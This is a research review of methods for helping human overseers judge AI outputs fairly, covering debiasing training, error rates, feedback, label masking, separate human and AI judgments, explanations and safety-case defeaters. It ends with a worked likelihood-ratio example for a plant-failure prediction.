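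Earlier trials of similar training fill some of these gaps. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and others reported that a single session with a computer game or video reduced several biases for at least two months. In 2019, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge reported that graduate students who had already had the training made better decisions on the Carter Racing case, without knowing it was a test. This is better evidence of transfer than the analysts' results, because the analysts answered the kinds of question researchers had long used to measure the bias, and nobody checked whether the analysts' later risk assessments improved.

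The training did little to change how impartial people thought they were. Both groups still thought they were less biased than average, and these opinions had no detectable relationship with how biased their answers were. An agency therefore learns little by asking reviewers whether they feel objective.

The training might help reviewers who look for evidence to support an AI's answer, as many participants in Recchia's guided research seem to have done. But it targets confirmation bias, and these trials did not measure whether trained people respond differently to an AI label. A reviewer could search carefully for contrary evidence and still find a result more credible because a machine produced it.

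### Stated error rates

The simplest way to stop readers guessing a source's accuracy from its name is to tell them how accurate it is. In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. When they were told each source's accuracy, participants used advice from every source more and relied most on the more accurate sources, whatever their type.

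An overseer should want this response, because accuracy influenced people more than the kind of source did. But a reviewer can't identify the wrong answers just from knowing that a source is right 80% of the time.

A stated error rate can also be misleading. Undark (2026) reports that firearms examiners may call more comparisons inconclusive when they know they are being tested. Suppose an examiner makes 10 errors in 100 comparisons. If the examiner instead calls the 20 hardest comparisons inconclusive, including eight that would have been errors, the error rate falls to 2 in 80, or 2.5%, without any improvement in skill. A developer could lower a model's error rate in the same way by leaving out cases for which the model gave no answer. Reviewers need to know how many cases the test excluded and whether real use would exclude them too.

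### Feedback after each decision

People can learn which adviser to trust by seeing whether the advice turned out to be right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability and similar subjects. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. Some models argued for the correct answer in each of the first four conversations, and others always argued for the wrong one. The researchers then measured how often the model persuaded people in the fifth conversation.

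When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, models with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and models with a bad record 21%. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48% respectively. People therefore couldn't recognise a consistently wrong model from its arguments alone, even after several conversations.

Feedback taught participants more about the model advising them than about the individual answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, models that had been right four times in a row also persuaded people of false answers in the fifth conversation. Across the experiments, true claims had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident. An overseer who has seen a model do well could likewise be persuaded by its next mistake.

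People may also learn too little from feedback. *Unrealistic optimism in advice taking* reports three studies in which participants watched advisers predict how a stock would perform. Despite repeated feedback, participants overestimated the advisers' accuracy and bet on their predictions more than the record justified. The researchers explain this with a model in which people start out optimistic and then give more weight to results that match their expectations.

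Few overseers receive feedback as quickly as these participants did. A chemical plant may run safely for a year because its control system is sound or because it never faced a heavy load. An agency could still give reviewers practice cases with known answers, but these would help only if they resembled real cases.

### Showing uncertainty

A single risk score can look more certain than it is. One reason is that similarly accurate models can rank the same person differently. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models to predict admission, one using a single year of data and the other using two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

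For each applicant, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to officers' decisions.

That conclusion is reasonable for large effects, but the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so the true effect could be as large as a quarter of the average chance of admission.

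The experiment also did not test whether information about uncertainty would have helped officers, because they never saw a range or learned that another model disagreed. Showing reviewers the scores from several equally accurate models is a sensible idea that still needs testing.

### Hiding the source label

If a label distorts judgment, an agency could hide it until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. Experiments have tested this for AI labels, but mostly on creative work.

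In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. They picked the AI-written passage 55.3% of the time without labels and 47.8% of the time when accurate labels showed which passage was AI-written. Two replications with different wording, one of which called the author "an award-winning AI", found a similar pattern. Hiding the label removed its influence, but the experiment can't show whether people judged better without it, because there was no objectively correct choice.

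Jia, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Detecting Metadata-Conditioned Response Drift in AI-Generated Visual Information Systems*, came closer to the procedure an agency might use. They had 92 people rate four AI-generated images without labels and then again with them. Ratings rose for the two images labelled "human" and fell for the two labelled "AI". Each image always had the same label, so features of the images could have contributed to the changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, describe another experiment in which people first rated an image without a label, then thought less of it after learning that AI had made it.

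Recording a first judgment therefore doesn't stop people from changing it once they see the label, but it makes the change visible, so an agency can ask for a reason. "The model has performed poorly on this kind of plant" would be a good reason, while "it was written by AI" would not be enough.

It is possible to hide from professionals whether evidence came from an AI system or a person. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed diagnostic material from either an AI system or a junior colleague and tried to identify the source. They were unsure in 48.3% of 1,519 cases, and in the rest they were right about half the time.

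Longer texts may be harder to disguise. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* warns that evaluators might recognise a model by its formatting or style even after researchers remove its name. Readers who can't tell may still guess, and their guess may depend on their opinion of the work. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which thousands of people judged whether humans or AI had made 50 pictures. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite.

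Many researchers don't say whether they hid the source of the answers from evaluators. Of the 142 healthcare studies reviewed in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, only 41 (29%) reported hiding it. Studies that collect ratings both with and without the source shown don't always allow a fair comparison. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated AI answers first with the model's name and later without it, but the questions were different each time.

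An agency could also replace the label with a neutral one. *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China* describes a planned trial in which doctors will receive an AI system's predictions under the name "Decision Support Tool". The comparison group will receive no predictions, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the neutral name.

Removing potentially biasing information doesn't always change expert judgment. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, gave fingerprint examiners and students different amounts of information about a case before they compared prints. Withholding irrelevant details had no detectable effect on either group. The experiment withheld case details rather than the source of the evidence, but it is a reason to test masking the source before relying on it.

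In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), some models gave a scientific paper a lower rating when it disclosed that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. The study suggests that organisers could require this disclosure but withhold it from the AI reviewer. This seems better than dropping disclosure, because a human editor may need to know who is responsible for the work. Adding a prominent AI warning instead could backfire, as it did when Lin and Zhang labelled false science posts.

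### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may not protect them by itself. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues first recorded an answer and a confidence rating, yet models that were always wrong still persuaded them almost half the time when they got no feedback. No group skipped this step, so it may still have helped somewhat.

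*Beyond AI advice* proposes having a person and an AI assess each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. In a simulation using more than 41,000 real decisions from ten datasets, including diagnoses by dermatologists and other specialists, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice directly. It did at least slightly better in every dataset. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

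But the procedure gained accuracy mainly by accepting more of the AI's answers. The table shows how often the final decision followed the AI after an initial disagreement.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person receives AI advice | 34% | 20% | 14 points |
| Second person breaks the tie | 71% | 53% | 18 points |

Treating these as rates of accepting good and bad advice gives a d′ of about 0.43 for people with advice and 0.48 for tiebreakers, so tiebreakers were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting more of the AI's answers improved accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice, which would be a serious drawback for an agency that mainly wants humans to catch the AI's mistakes.

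Rewards for accuracy may also encourage people to think for themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice rarely declined to answer. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. Paying them for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. Adding "insufficient evidence" as a possible conclusion on a review form may therefore not be enough to get reviewers to choose it.

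### Explanations from the AI

An explanation gives reviewers something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy on a set of reasoning puzzles, while adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. It also found that on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, a language model's explanations helped people accept its correct answers and override its wrong ones.

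The difference may arise because a reader can check each step of an LSAT argument against the text. If so, an explanation of why a sensor reading implies a fault would help an engineer more than a list of the variables that influenced a risk score. The study did not test this, and its tasks differed in other ways.

*Beyond AI advice* also examined 16 sets of results in which the AI explained its answers. Keeping human and AI judgments separate was clearly more accurate in 11 of them. It was less accurate in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people could hardly detect without help. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations was no better than AI advice alone. An agency should therefore test an explanation on cases where the AI is wrong before assuming it helps reviewers.

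### Assigned challengers and written defeaters

Safety experts often recommend assigning someone to find faults. In their paper on confidence in AI safety cases, Barrett and colleagues propose that developers use both internal and external challengers, because a team is likely to have blind spots about its own system. They did not test whether challengers improve reviewers' decisions. The best evidence comes from practice. For example, BlackBerry QNX's engineers found more than twenty previously missed problems when they started looking for reasons their system might be unsafe.

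A written defeater records a challenge in the safety case itself. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how the framework's software handles defeaters. A reviewer attaches a doubt to any claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument, and the doubt can start as vaguely as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone investigates it, the software treats the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case.

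The investigation then becomes a small argument within the case. If it confirms the doubt, the developers have to change the case or the system, or explicitly accept the remaining risk. If it refutes the doubt, the record stays in the case for later reviewers. This process makes it harder to overlook an unresolved problem when the summary sounds confident.

The method still depends on someone thinking of the doubt. The software accepts each step unless a reviewer objects, and it checks whether evidence is present but not how good it is. A case that nobody challenged could therefore look as complete as one that held up under a thorough search for faults. Bloomfield and colleagues offer defeaters as a guard against confirmation bias, but their report contains no experiment on reviewers. A test could give two groups of safety engineers the same flawed cases, ask only one group to write defeaters,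 and count both the faults each group found and the sound claims it rejected.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main evidence | People tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against confirmation bias | Less bias straight after training; earlier trials found lasting effects and some transfer | National risk analysts, students | Good support for reducing confirmation bias; untested for AI labels |
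| Stated accuracy | People relied more on accurate sources, whatever their type | Participants in one advice study | Promising, if the figure comes from realistic tests |
| Feedback after each decision | People learned to distinguish reliable advisers from unreliable ones | Students in the first of four experiments | Good support where feedback is quick; doesn't reveal which answers are wrong |
| Displayed uncertainty | The admissions experiment varied the score but showed no uncertainty | None | Untested here |
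| Hiding the AI label | Labels changed opinions of literary passages and images | Mostly non-specialists | Works for some creative material; untested for technical evidence |
| Separate human and AI judgments | More accurate in simulations with all ten datasets | Non-specialists and medical experts | Good support when the AI is usually right; misses more AI errors |
| Rewards for accuracy | Less use of AI and more correct answers | Participants in one series of studies | Promising |
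| AI explanations | Helped on one task but only raised confidence on another | Non-specialists and dermatologists | Mixed |
| Challengers and written defeaters | Experience from real safety cases | Engineers and reviewers, without comparison groups | Recommended practice, not yet tested |

### Assessing a machine-learning result

Suppose a safety reviewer is about to receive this result: "Our machine-learning model, which is 90% accurate, predicts that the control system at Plant 14 will fail within a year." About one in ten such systems fails in a year.

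A colleague first gives the reviewer the plant's maintenance records but not the prediction. The records look ordinary, so the reviewer writes down a 10% chance of failure and recommends no special inspection.

The colleague then passes on the prediction without the words "machine-learning" and replaces "90% accurate" with the model's results on 1,000 earlier systems:

| | System failed | System did not fail |
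|---|---|---|
| Model predicted failure | 80 | 80 |
| Model predicted no failure | 20 | 820 |

The model was right about 900 of the 1,000 systems, so the claim of 90% accuracy is true. But a model that never predicted failure would have been right just as often. The reviewer needs the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (80/100) / (80/900) = 9

odds after the prediction = (1/9) × 9 = 1 to 1, or 50%

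The prediction should raise the reviewer's estimate from 10% to 50%. A reader who took "90% accurate" to mean a 90% chance of failure would make the estimate much too high. If the reviewer had already changed the 10% estimate because of the maintenance records, updating it again on the prediction could count those records twice, because the model may have used them too.

The reviewer should also ask whether the developer used any of the 1,000 systems to train the model, and whether the test left out any that the model couldn't score. A prediction from a second, equally accurate model trained on a different year's data would also be useful. If the second model predicts no failure, the first model's warning may depend on an arbitrary choice of training data.

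The reviewer's first recommendation now conflicts with the model's output, so a second reviewer who has seen neither could decide whether to inspect. An agency that worries more about missed failures than unnecessary inspections could inspect whenever the reviewer or the model flags a problem.

Someone other than the model's developer should also write down the best reason to doubt the prediction. For example, the earlier failures may all have involved an old type of pressure sensor that Plant 14 has replaced. This step has no experimental support yet, but it takes little effort and gives the inspectors something specific to check.

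The reviewer learns that the prediction came from machine learning only after making an initial estimate. If the estimate then rises from 50% to 65%, the reviewer should have to name a new fact that justifies the change.
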